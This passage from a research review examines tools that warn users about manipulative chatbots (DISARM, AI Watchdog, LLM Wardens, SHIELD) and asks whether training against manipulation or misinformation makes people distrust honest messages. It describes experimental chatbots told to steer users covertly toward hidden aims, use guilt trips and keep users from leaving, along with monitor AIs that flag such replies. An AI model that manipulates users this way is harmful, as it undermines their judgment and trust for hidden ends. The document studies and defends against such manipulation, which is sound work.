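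This design came from interviews with 12 people who had tried an earlier version. The earlier version had a detailed panel that stayed open beside the chat, and they hardly used it because there was too much to read.

Participants rated how true a statement was, from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. Their ratings moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim without DISARM and 3.3 points with it, which is 78% less. The plausible range for the difference is 7.9 to 16.3 points, so DISARM prevented somewhere between about half of the shift and all of it.

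The exact percentage is also uncertain because participants chose from topics on which they had given low ratings, and low ratings tend to rise when people answer again, whatever happens in between. No participants talked to an honest chatbot, so the study couldn't measure how large this rise would have been. The rise should have been similar in both groups, so it doesn't explain the difference between them.

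Participants may also have guessed that they weren't supposed to change their minds, since DISARM told them that the chatbot was manipulating them and what its goal was. But similar information also had a large effect in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, where reading a campaign chatbot's instructions halved its influence.

DISARM explains the manipulation after it has started, so strictly speaking it isn't inoculation, though Smith and colleagues describe it as a way to inoculate users. The tutorial teaches people something they could use later, but the researchers didn't test them again without the tags.

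DISARM also lowered people's trust in the chatbot, as the table shows. All ratings are on seven-point scales.

| Statement | Without DISARM | With DISARM |
|---|---|---|
| This chatbot had good intentions | 5.02 | 3.51 |
| This chatbot was ethical | 4.59 | 2.81 |
| This chatbot was capable | 5.09 | 4.09 |
| I plan to act on some of its advice | 4.24 | 3.23 |
| AI assistants have their users' best interests in mind (before → after) | 4.60 → 4.54 | 4.61 → 4.18 |
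| AI assistants are honest about what they are trying to do (before → after) | 5.03 → 4.52 | 4.83 → 4.26 |

Lower trust in this chatbot was justified, because it was working against its users. Trust in AI assistants generally fell in both groups, but people gave those final ratings after the researchers had told everyone about the hidden aim. Ratings fell clearly more with DISARM on only one of the four general questions, the one about users' best interests.

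### How people pushed back

DISARM never suggested what to say to the chatbot. Smith and colleagues read all 1,927 messages from people who used DISARM and sorted them by type of response. A message could belong to more than one category.

| Response | Share of messages | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No resistance | 40.5% | "Ok thank you, that could be helpful" |
| Arguing with the content | 28.4% | "Provide citations." |
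| Changing how the chatbot responds, or setting limits | 24.0% | "could you stop pushing the paid apps" |
| Showing disbelief, unease or anger | 7.0% | "go eff yourself" |
| Confronting its motives | 4.6% | "are you trying to manipulate me" |

People disputed the chatbot's claims about six times as often as they questioned why it was making them. These figures include messages sent before DISARM showed its first notice, so they probably understate how much people resisted afterwards. The researchers didn't classify messages from people without DISARM, so we can't tell whether the tool made people push back more.

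People who resisted less tended to move further towards the chatbot's aim. This doesn't show that arguing protects people, because someone who finds the advice convincing has less reason to argue. Arguing may also be a poor response to a companion chatbot that discourages its user from leaving. In the Jessie experiment, angry users wrote more messages, which kept them in the conversation.

### Can a detector find manipulation in the text?

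Before each reply, the chatbot wrote a plan that named at most one tactic and one hidden aim. DISARM took its notices from that plan, so it didn't have to detect manipulation itself. A tool for use with a commercial companion app would have to detect it from the conversation alone.

Smith and colleagues tried to label replies from the text alone but gave up. Two of them separately labelled 100 replies, and their agreement had a kappa between 0.35 and 0.49, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model's agreement with their labels was barely better than chance, with a kappa between 0.01 and 0.11.

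The disagreement between the two researchers may be harder to fix than the weak classifier. If people who study manipulation can't agree on which replies are manipulative, it is unclear what a correct warning would be. *CogManip* (2026) reports a similar problem with its human raters, who used very different ranges when they scored manipulation in 1,680 dialogues. Even after adjustment for this, their scores correlated at only 0.46 with an AI judge's.

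AI Watchdog did much better, using only the text. Its classifier, Meta's Llama 3.3, agreed with the experiment's script on 92% of messages when the researchers were choosing among nine models, and on about 80% during the experiment. But the manipulation was also much easier to spot. For example, the chatbot had instructions to describe one option warmly in two or three sentences and the other in exactly one plain sentence, and the classifier had instructions to look for several sentences about one option and one about the other. Companies that want to manipulate their users won't give a classifier such a description of their methods.

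Still, the dog barked at about four of the 18 honest messages each person saw, so nearly a third of its warnings were false alarms. A few of these warnings may have been correct, because the chatbot could manipulate people without being told to, but human coders found manipulation in only 2% of the messages meant to be honest. The compliance figures cover only the steered choices, so they don't show whether the false alarms also put people off good suggestions.

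In *MentalManip* (2024), GPT-4 Turbo labelled 312 of 899 harmless dialogues as manipulative, and two Llama 2 models mislabelled nearly all of them. Detectors have improved since then, but if manipulation is rare, even a low rate of false alarms can mean that most warnings are false.

*Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions* (Ben-Zion, Raffelhüschen and colleagues, 2025) describes SHIELD, the detector closest to what a companion app would need. SHIELD looks for replies that use guilt, encourage excessive attachment or discourage other relationships, among other things. It caught 59.4% of the bad replies and wrongly flagged 5.1% of the acceptable ones. The test used single exchanges based on invented messages, relied on one researcher to decide which replies were bad, and involved no users.

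In that test, about 13% of replies were bad, and 63% of SHIELD's alarms were correct. Suppose only 2% of a companion's replies were manipulative. Out of 1,000 replies, SHIELD would flag about 12 of the 20 manipulative ones and about 50 others, so four out of five alarms would be false.

One solution might be to run the detector only when the user says goodbye. In the audit by De Freitas and colleagues, 31% of replies to goodbyes were manipulative. If SHIELD's error rates stayed the same, more than four out of five alarms would be correct. The error rates might rise, though, because an affectionate goodnight can look a lot like a guilt trip. Similarly, the scam detector in *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) wrongly flagged 2.7% of ordinary conversations but 6.6% of harmless ones that resembled scams.

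### When an imperfect detector is good enough

A detector may not need to label every tactic correctly to be useful. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) had 120 people make four decisions with an AI's help: whom to hire, which files to share, which business plan to pitch and which fund to invest in. Each person met two honest AIs and two that tried to steer them towards a bad choice. Half of the design added a "warden", a second AI model that read only the conversation and sent the user private advice when it flagged possible manipulation.

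The steering AIs succeeded 65.4% of the time without the warden and 30.4% with it, even though the warden was a weaker model than the AI it monitored. The reduction was clear for every decision except hiring. In one case, the warden warned that the AI was "using guilt and peer pressure" to promote the riskier business plan.

This is the only one of the three experiments that also tested honest AIs. When an honest AI was helping them, people were 8.6 percentage points less likely to make the right choice with the warden than without it. In the investment task, for instance, the warden sometimes treated an honest recommendation of the best fund as an attempt to steer the user.

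The warden prevented about four times as many bad choices per manipulative conversation as it caused per honest one. It would therefore cause more bad choices than it prevented if more than about four in five conversations were honest. This is a rough guide, because some mistakes do more harm than others. For example, people who refused an honest request for access to a folder usually offered to share the specific files instead.

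Part of the warden's success may come from good advice rather than from exposing manipulation. It told one person to stick to their own calculations because these pointed to the best fund. A warden for a companion app could similarly remind users of decisions they had already made, such as going to bed.

### Could a warning tool keep people in the conversation?

Smith and colleagues worry that a tool like DISARM could become a "protective honeypot", which warns people about manipulation but also makes them feel safe enough to stay in the conversation. In their experiment, people with DISARM were harder to persuade, but participants had to send at least seven messages, so the experiment couldn't test whether the tool made people more likely to stay.

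This matters more for a companion than for an adviser. Someone who wants financial advice may reasonably keep talking to a biased chatbot if they can see the bias. But if a companion's messages are designed to keep the user from leaving, they have still worked when the user stays another 20 minutes to inspect the tags.

Users who expect a warning whenever a message is manipulative may also wrongly assume that a message without one is honest. SHIELD missed four in ten bad replies, and AI Watchdog missed about one in eight. Wachowiak's participants rated their trust in the warden at 3.9 out of 5 on average, although it was sometimes wrong. None of these studies tested whether people trusted unflagged messages more.

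Smith and colleagues recommend that warning tools also offer a way out, such as starting a new conversation, asking a different source or stopping. For a companion app, the tool could respond to a second guilt trip with a button that closes the chat. They also argue that the chatbot itself should change when a user objects, so that users don't have to keep defending themselves against the same system.

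Users would also have to trust whoever runs the tool. AI Watchdog changed people's choices without making them more aware of manipulation, and Poonsiriwong and colleagues note that a company could use the same method to steer people for its own purposes. A live detector has to read every message, which could reveal which users are easiest to influence. The researchers therefore want independent audits of such tools and detectors that run on the user's own device, which their prototype doesn't yet do.

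### Combining training with live warnings

Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest combining advance training with live warnings. In their experiment, the two briefed groups flagged manipulative messages most often, while the group that saw warnings they could dismiss complied least. The differences in flagging could be due to chance, though, and no group got both a briefing and live warnings.

Training and live warnings would probably help each other. Training could explain beforehand what a tag such as "emotional pressure" means, so that users don't have to work it out while a companion is pleading with them. Each warning could then act as a small booster by getting the user to apply the lesson again. Training could also help users with messages the detector misses.

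But people might also rely on the detector instead of their own judgment. In an earlier experiment, an AI helped people judge misinformation, and their accuracy without its help declined over four weeks. Something similar could happen to users who depend on a detector's warnings, or they may stop paying attention to the warnings if they appear too often.

A proper test would compare four groups: training, live warnings, both, and neither. Participants would use an AI companion for several weeks and could leave a conversation at any time. The researchers would then switch off the warnings and measure how long people stayed after saying goodnight.

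## When does training make people distrust honest messages too?

Training is most likely to make people distrust honest messages when it shows them mainly manipulative ones and never corrects them for being too suspicious. Researchers disagree about how often this happens with training against misinformation. There is little evidence either way for chatbots, because most of the experiments had no honest chatbot for comparison.

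### Telling discernment from suspicion

Suppose people flag 60% of a chatbot's manipulative messages before a course and 75% after it. They may have become better at telling manipulative messages from honest ones, or just more suspicious. Researchers can distinguish the two by comparing how many honest messages people flag before and after the course.

Signal detection theory, a method that grew out of research on radar operators in the Second World War, measures the two separately. Let *H* be the share of manipulative messages that someone calls manipulative, and *F* the share of honest messages that they call manipulative. Then:

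Discernment: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

Response bias: *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. It is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. Someone who flags honest and manipulative messages equally often has a *d′* of 0, and a higher *d′* means better discernment. A negative *c* means the person leans towards calling messages manipulative, and a positive *c* towards calling them honest.

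| | *H* | *F* | *d′* | *c* | Share of suspicions that are correct if 1 message in 20 is manipulative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the course | 60% | 30% | 0.78 | 0.14 | 9.5% |
| After a course that only raises suspicion | 75% | 46% | 0.77 | −0.29 | 7.9% |
| After a course that improves discernment | 75% | 30% | 1.20 | −0.08 | 11.6% |

People catch 75% of the manipulative messages after either course. But after the course that only raises suspicion, there is hardly any change in *d′*, which measures how well people tell manipulative messages from honest ones. After the better course, people flag more messages overall, so *c*, which measures their reluctance to flag, falls a little, but all the extra flags are on manipulative messages.

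The last column shows the effect in ordinary use, where most messages are probably honest. If 100 of 2,000 messages were manipulative and 1,900 were honest, people would flag 60 manipulative messages and 570 honest ones before the course. The course that only raises suspicion would help them catch 15 more manipulative messages, but they would also distrust 304 more honest ones. It would do more good than harm only if missing a manipulative message is more than 20 times as bad as doubting an honest one.

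Even after the better course, about eight in nine of the messages people flagged would be honest. For half of the flagged messages to be manipulative, people who catch 75% of manipulative messages could flag only about 4% of honest ones, which requires a *d′* of about 2.4. This problem is easy to miss on a test in which half the messages are manipulative, because even the people who had only become more suspicious would be right about 62% of the messages they flagged.

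More suspicion is sometimes appropriate, though. *Spotting False News and Doubting True News, A Meta-Analysis of News Judgments* argues that training should encourage scepticism if people are too gullible and trust if they are too sceptical. Sabour's participants found a manipulative chatbot about as helpful as a neutral one, so they would probably have benefited from more suspicion.

### Did the games teach people to spot fake news?

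Much of the dispute is about two games, *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, the second of which takes five minutes and is about COVID-19 misinformation. *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalysed data from five papers that had found the games effective. Participants had rated true and fake news items on a seven-point scale before and after playing.

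Modirrousta-Galian and Higham treated each point on the scale as the cutoff for believing an item. For each cutoff, they plotted the share of true items that passed against the share of fake items that passed. The area under the resulting curve measures discernment, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect judgement, and doesn't depend on the bell-curve assumptions behind *d′*. The table shows how much people changed from before to after, in standard deviations.

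| | Played an inoculation game | Played Tetris or nothing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discernment | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.08 (could be chance) |
| Readiness to call any item false | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.41 |

Games designed to help people spot fake news reportedly made them more suspicious of all news without making them better at telling true from fake. The evidence that the games increased suspicion is stronger than the evidence that they failed to improve discernment. The reported statistics are compatible with anything from a loss in discernment of about 0.2 standard deviations to a gain of about 0.4, so the games may still have helped modestly.

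The reanalysis also casts doubt on some of the evidence about how long inoculation lasts. In the three-month *Bad News* experiment, ratings of fake headlines fell after the game and stayed low, but the main analysis left out the ratings of true headlines. When Modirrousta-Galian and Higham included them, they found no clear change in discernment at any point. The game may have made players more suspicious for three months without making them better at telling true headlines from fake ones. However, the test had only three true headlines, which is very few for measuring discernment.

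Ratings of fake news can fall more than ratings of true news without any improvement in discernment, although researchers had often taken the larger fall to mean that discernment had improved. Suppose someone flags 50% of fake items and 7% of true ones, which gives a *d′* of 1.5. If they simply become more suspicious, they might flag 69% and 16%. The gap has grown from 43 to 53 percentage points, but *d′* is still 1.5.

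*Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) points out that the same problem affects scores that subtract the average rating of false items from the average rating of true ones. The booster experiments by Maertens and colleagues used such a score, so some of the improvement they found could also come from suspicion.

Training makes people more suspicious of some messages than others. In one of the reanalysed experiments, *Bad News* made people more suspicious of a set of headlines that was hard to judge but not of an easier set. In the largest data set, the 13,564 players seemed to get slightly better at telling true headlines from fake ones. The two true headlines in that test came from major news stories, so players had little reason to doubt them, while the researchers had invented the fake ones. Training people to resist chatbot manipulation would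 therefore probably make them most suspicious of honest messages that resemble it, such as an affectionate goodnight.

Two studies that collected new data also found no clear gain in discernment. In *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023), four student teams at the University of Victoria in Canada each repeated one of the original experiments, using eight true posts instead of three and 353 undergraduates in total. Among people who played *Bad News*, belief in false posts fell by 0.58 standard deviations and belief in true posts by 0.51. Three quarters of the posts were false, so some suspicion was reasonable, but people who played Tetris saw the same mixture and their belief did not clearly fall.

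The other study followed up an Indian experiment with 1,002 people that, unusually, had found a moderate gain in discernment. Everyone in that experiment rated one set of headlines before playing and another afterwards, so the second set may simply have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues had 150 Indian participants rate the same headlines, but reversed the order of the two sets for about half of them. Neither discernment nor response bias clearly changed, which suggests that *Bad News* does not always make people more suspicious. However, the study had no control group, used only two true headlines in each test and could have missed a small benefit.

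### Why a larger analysis disagrees

Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) reached a much more favourable conclusion in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*. They reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 people and found that both games and videos made people better at telling reliable news from unreliable news, without making them more suspicious of news in general.

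In *Helping people spot misinformation*, an account of the dispute, Stafford praises the analysis for its open data and for having a plan fixed in advance. His main reservation is that all 33 experiments come from the same extended research group. If they share a flaw, such as fake news with unrealistically obvious signs, combining them will not remove it. The same caution applies to the other side, because Modirrousta-Galian and Higham also wrote the Indian study, with one co-author.

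The two analyses may have reached different results partly because they covered different kinds of training. The 2023 reanalysis included only two games, while the later one also included videos. The tests may have differed too. The video experiments described earlier asked people to tell manipulative posts from neutral ones, whereas most of the game experiments asked them to judge true and fake news. Pennycook's experiments showed that training can improve people's ability to spot manipulation without improving their ability to tell true news from fake.

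The choice of headlines could also explain part of the disagreement. When a test has only two or three true headlines, one that is very famous or sounds implausible can change the result. Adding experiments reduces this problem only if they use different headlines.

An earlier meta-analysis, *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, covered 42 studies with 42,530 people. It found that inoculation made people better overall at telling credible information from misinformation, but only 12 of the studies measured this. Seabrooke and colleagues also note that in the experiments included in both this meta-analysis and the 2023 reanalysis, inoculation mostly seemed to lower the credibility of real news.

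Inoculation can sometimes work without spreading distrust. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* tested, among other treatments, an inoculation focused on accuracy. It made people slightly better (by 0.11 standard deviations) at recognizing false statements that favoured delaying climate action, but barely changed how they judged true statements, whether these supported climate action or delay.

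Inoculation can probably improve discernment a little, but some versions of the games also seem to have made people more suspicious of true news. Leder, Schellinger and colleagues, including two of the original *Bad News* researchers, found this side effect when they tested ways to fix it.

### Distrust from warnings and fact-checks

Other ways of fighting misinformation can also spread distrust. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation, along with an alternative version of each, on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong.

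In the United States and Poland, nearly all of these treatments reduced belief in false claims, but they largely reduced belief in true claims too. The effects in Hong Kong were in similar directions but could have been due to chance. Most of the treatments did not change general trust in any of the three countries, so people may doubt individual true claims without becoming cynical overall.

Stafford describes this study as independent evidence that inoculation increases scepticism. The study tested other treatments, though, so it shows that the risk is real but not that inoculation poses this risk.

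General warnings are the clearest case, because they give people a reason to doubt messages without helping them decide which ones. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham cite a 2020 experiment by Clayton and colleagues in which a general warning about misleading information on social media lowered belief in both true and false headlines.

Warnings about deepfakes, which are realistic fake videos made with AI, have had a similar effect. John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow tested such warnings in two survey experiments, which they reported in 2022. The warnings did not help people pick out fake political videos, but they made people more likely to think a video was fake even when it was real. Such warnings may be especially hard to use well because a good deepfake has few visible flaws.

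A warning that chatbots can be manipulative could have the same weakness. A user who reads it learns that some messages may be guilt trips, but not how a guilt trip differs from a companion saying it enjoyed the conversation.

### Does practice with honest examples help?

Players of *Bad News* spend about 15 minutes producing misinformation and get little practice recognizing reliable news. *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions* (Leder, Schellinger and colleagues, 2024) tested adding an exercise at the end in which people judge real and fake posts and learn whether they were right.

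In their first experiment, 191 people played *Bad News* and then rated 12 new posts. Half the players received feedback on each rating. A week later, everyone re-rated the posts they had seen before the game, on which nobody had received feedback. The feedback group lowered its ratings of fake posts by 0.56 standard deviations more than the other group did, and raised its ratings of real posts by 1.03 standard deviations more. The effect on trust in real news is large, but the test included only three real posts.

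Leder and colleagues then added shorter exercises to the public versions of *Bad News* and a similar game, *Harmony Square*. When players of *Harmony Square* wrongly called a real headline misleading, the game warned them against being too sceptical and told them that "sometimes a headline is just a headline." Playing either game without the exercise reduced players' trust in real news, while playing with it increased their trust. Players who did the exercise were no better at detecting misinformation than those who got no feedback, so the benefit came mainly from fewer false suspicions.

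In their signal detection analysis, discernment improved by 0.39 standard deviations with the exercise in *Harmony Square* and by 0.06 to 0.19 in three experiments with *Bad News*. Seabrooke and colleagues call the *Bad News* improvement negligible, which seems fair for two of the experiments but a little harsh for the third. In the experiments on the public games, Leder and colleagues did not randomly assign players to the feedback exercise. They switched it on and off at different times, so the players in each period may have differed.

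Other evidence on feedback is mixed. In *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation through an Online Game Based on the Inoculation Theory* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2023), people in China judged eight false claims and four facts about COVID-19 and were told immediately whether they were right and why. A week later, they still scored better than an untrained group. The score combined ratings of equal numbers of facts and false claims, so more suspicion would have lowered it for the facts while raising it for the false claims. This makes general suspicion a less likely explanation for the improvement but doesn't rule it out.

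By contrast, *Effects of inductive learning and gamification on news veracity discernment* (Modirrousta-Galian, Higham and Seabrooke, 2023) compared people given practice and feedback on many true and fake news items with people who played *Bad News* or received no training. With 282 participants, it found no clear difference in discernment.

Feedback can only help if honest and manipulative messages differ in ways people can learn. Seabrooke and colleagues suggest that part of the problem with *Bad News* is that some of the techniques it teaches also appear in reliable news. Reputable newspapers can be highly polarized, for example, so polarizing language is a poor sign that a story is false.

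Training people to spot emotional manipulation also risks making them distrust honest messages, because honest messages can be emotional too. An exercise could use pairs of equally warm messages, where only one makes it harder for the user to leave. For example, "I enjoyed tonight, sleep well" could be paired with "I enjoyed tonight, do you really have to leave?" Users who flagged both as manipulative would learn that affection alone isn't manipulative. Nobody appears to have tested such an exercise.

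The kind of feedback also matters. In one version of Leder's exercise, people learned that the correct rating for a fake post was the lowest possible one, and almost half of them later gave fake posts that rating. Leder and colleagues warn that this feedback rewards black-and-white thinking. Such thinking would work badly with chatbots, because a message can be both kind and slightly manipulative, as when the companion told its user she would meet lots of people "and you have me."

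The exercise should probably also include more honest messages than manipulative ones. Someone who practises on equal numbers of each may expect half of a chatbot's messages to be manipulative, when the true share could be one in 20.

### Ignoring warnings is different from becoming cynical

Repeated warnings can fail because people stop noticing them. This habituation doesn't make people more suspicious, so a user who dismisses the same banner every night may trust the chatbot as much as before the banner appeared. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research showing that people habituate to repeated warnings, but varying a warning's appearance can slow habituation. They also cite brain-imaging research in which people were more likely to disregard warnings that interrupted another task.

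Cynicism is almost the opposite problem. Someone who sees a lot of manipulation, or a lot of warnings about it, may conclude that chatbots are always trying to manipulate them. They would then flag more honest messages as well as more manipulative ones, like people who take the course that only raises suspicion in the example above.

Repeated manipulation might also make people resigned. A resigned user recognizes the guilt trip but stays anyway, because every app seems to do the same and resisting feels pointless. This user could have a high *d′* and still be unprotected against manipulation.

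There is very little direct evidence that repeated exposure to manipulative chatbots, or to warnings about them, makes people cynical or resigned. No experiment seems to have followed users for months and measured how they respond to honest messages. After eight weeks with a covertly persuasive chatbot, Velez's participants were slightly more likely to think it was biased, which it was. The woman in Chen and Hiniker's interviews who was scared to try another AI relationship may have come to distrust AI companions in general, but her experience was extreme, and one interview can't show how common her reaction is.

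Designers need to know which of these problems a warning causes, because a remedy for one can worsen another. If users have stopped noticing warnings, designers might vary them or make them more prominent, but that could make things worse for cynical users, who already distrust everything the chatbot writes. Cynical users need evidence that some messages are honest, and resigned users need an easy way to leave or a better product to switch to.

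False alarms could contribute to both habituation and cynicism, because some users may learn to ignore a detector that is often wrong, while others may believe it and distrust honest messages. Poonsiriwong and colleagues mention an experiment on live fact-checking in which a faulty monitor steered people away from accurate content.

### Few chatbot studies included an honest chatbot

Orchinik and Rand's chatbots all tried to persuade people, Ibrahim's always flattered them, and the one in the DISARM experiment manipulated everyone who used it. Greater distrust of these chatbots was at least partly justified, and none of the three studies can show whether the same people would have distrusted an honest chatbot.

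LLMimic's test came closer, because one of its three chatbots asked for donations to a real charity. But a charity appeal is still an attempt to persuade, so the test can't show how the tutorial affects trust in ordinary advice.

Wachowiak and colleagues did include honest AIs, but they tested live warnings, so the cost they found may not apply to training.

The clearest warning sign comes from Puppart and Aru's study of Estonian students, which included both correct and incorrect ChatGPT answers. The formulas above apply to their results if we count a rejected wrong answer as a correct suspicion and a rejected correct answer as a false one.

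| What students read | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short introduction | 44.1% | 19.1% | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Longer text on ChatGPT's mistakes | 51.3% | 36.8% | 0.37 | 0.15 |

The students who read the longer text were more suspicious and appear to have been about half as good at telling wrong answers from correct ones. With only 36 students, the true difference in discernment could be much smaller or absent. These figures also come from group averages, and calculating *d′* for each student could give a different result. But looking only at wrong answers would be misleading, because the longer text seemed to help a little on those.

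### What people lose by distrusting too much

Doubting the truth can do more harm than believing something false. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham compare people who reject sound evidence that COVID-19 vaccines work with people who believe that 5G towers cause the disease. Rejecting the vaccine evidence can lead to deaths, while the belief about 5G has led people to vandalize towers.

With a chatbot, the most obvious risk is that users will reject good advice. A chatbot that tells someone with chest pain to call an ambulance creates urgency and fear, which manipulators also commonly use. Someone who has learned to treat both as signs of manipulation might wait until morning to get help. A user trained to resist guilt trips might ignore a chatbot's suggestion that their sister has a reason to be hurt.

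People could also lose support that was helping them. An isolated user who comes to see every kind message as a trick may stop confiding in the chatbot without finding anyone else to talk to. Nguyen and colleagues point out that attachment to a chatbot isn't always harmful. A course that only makes people feel foolish for enjoying a companion could therefore leave some of them worse off. Training against flattery could lead people to dismiss praise they had earned.

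The harm from distrusting an honest message varies widely. Doubting honest advice about chest pain could be fatal, whereas someone who doubts an honest "sleep well" loses almost nothing. Counting how many honest messages people flag gives both mistakes equal weight. Tests of training should therefore include honest messages that are both emotional and important, since people can easily mistake these for manipulation and may lose the most by ignoring them.
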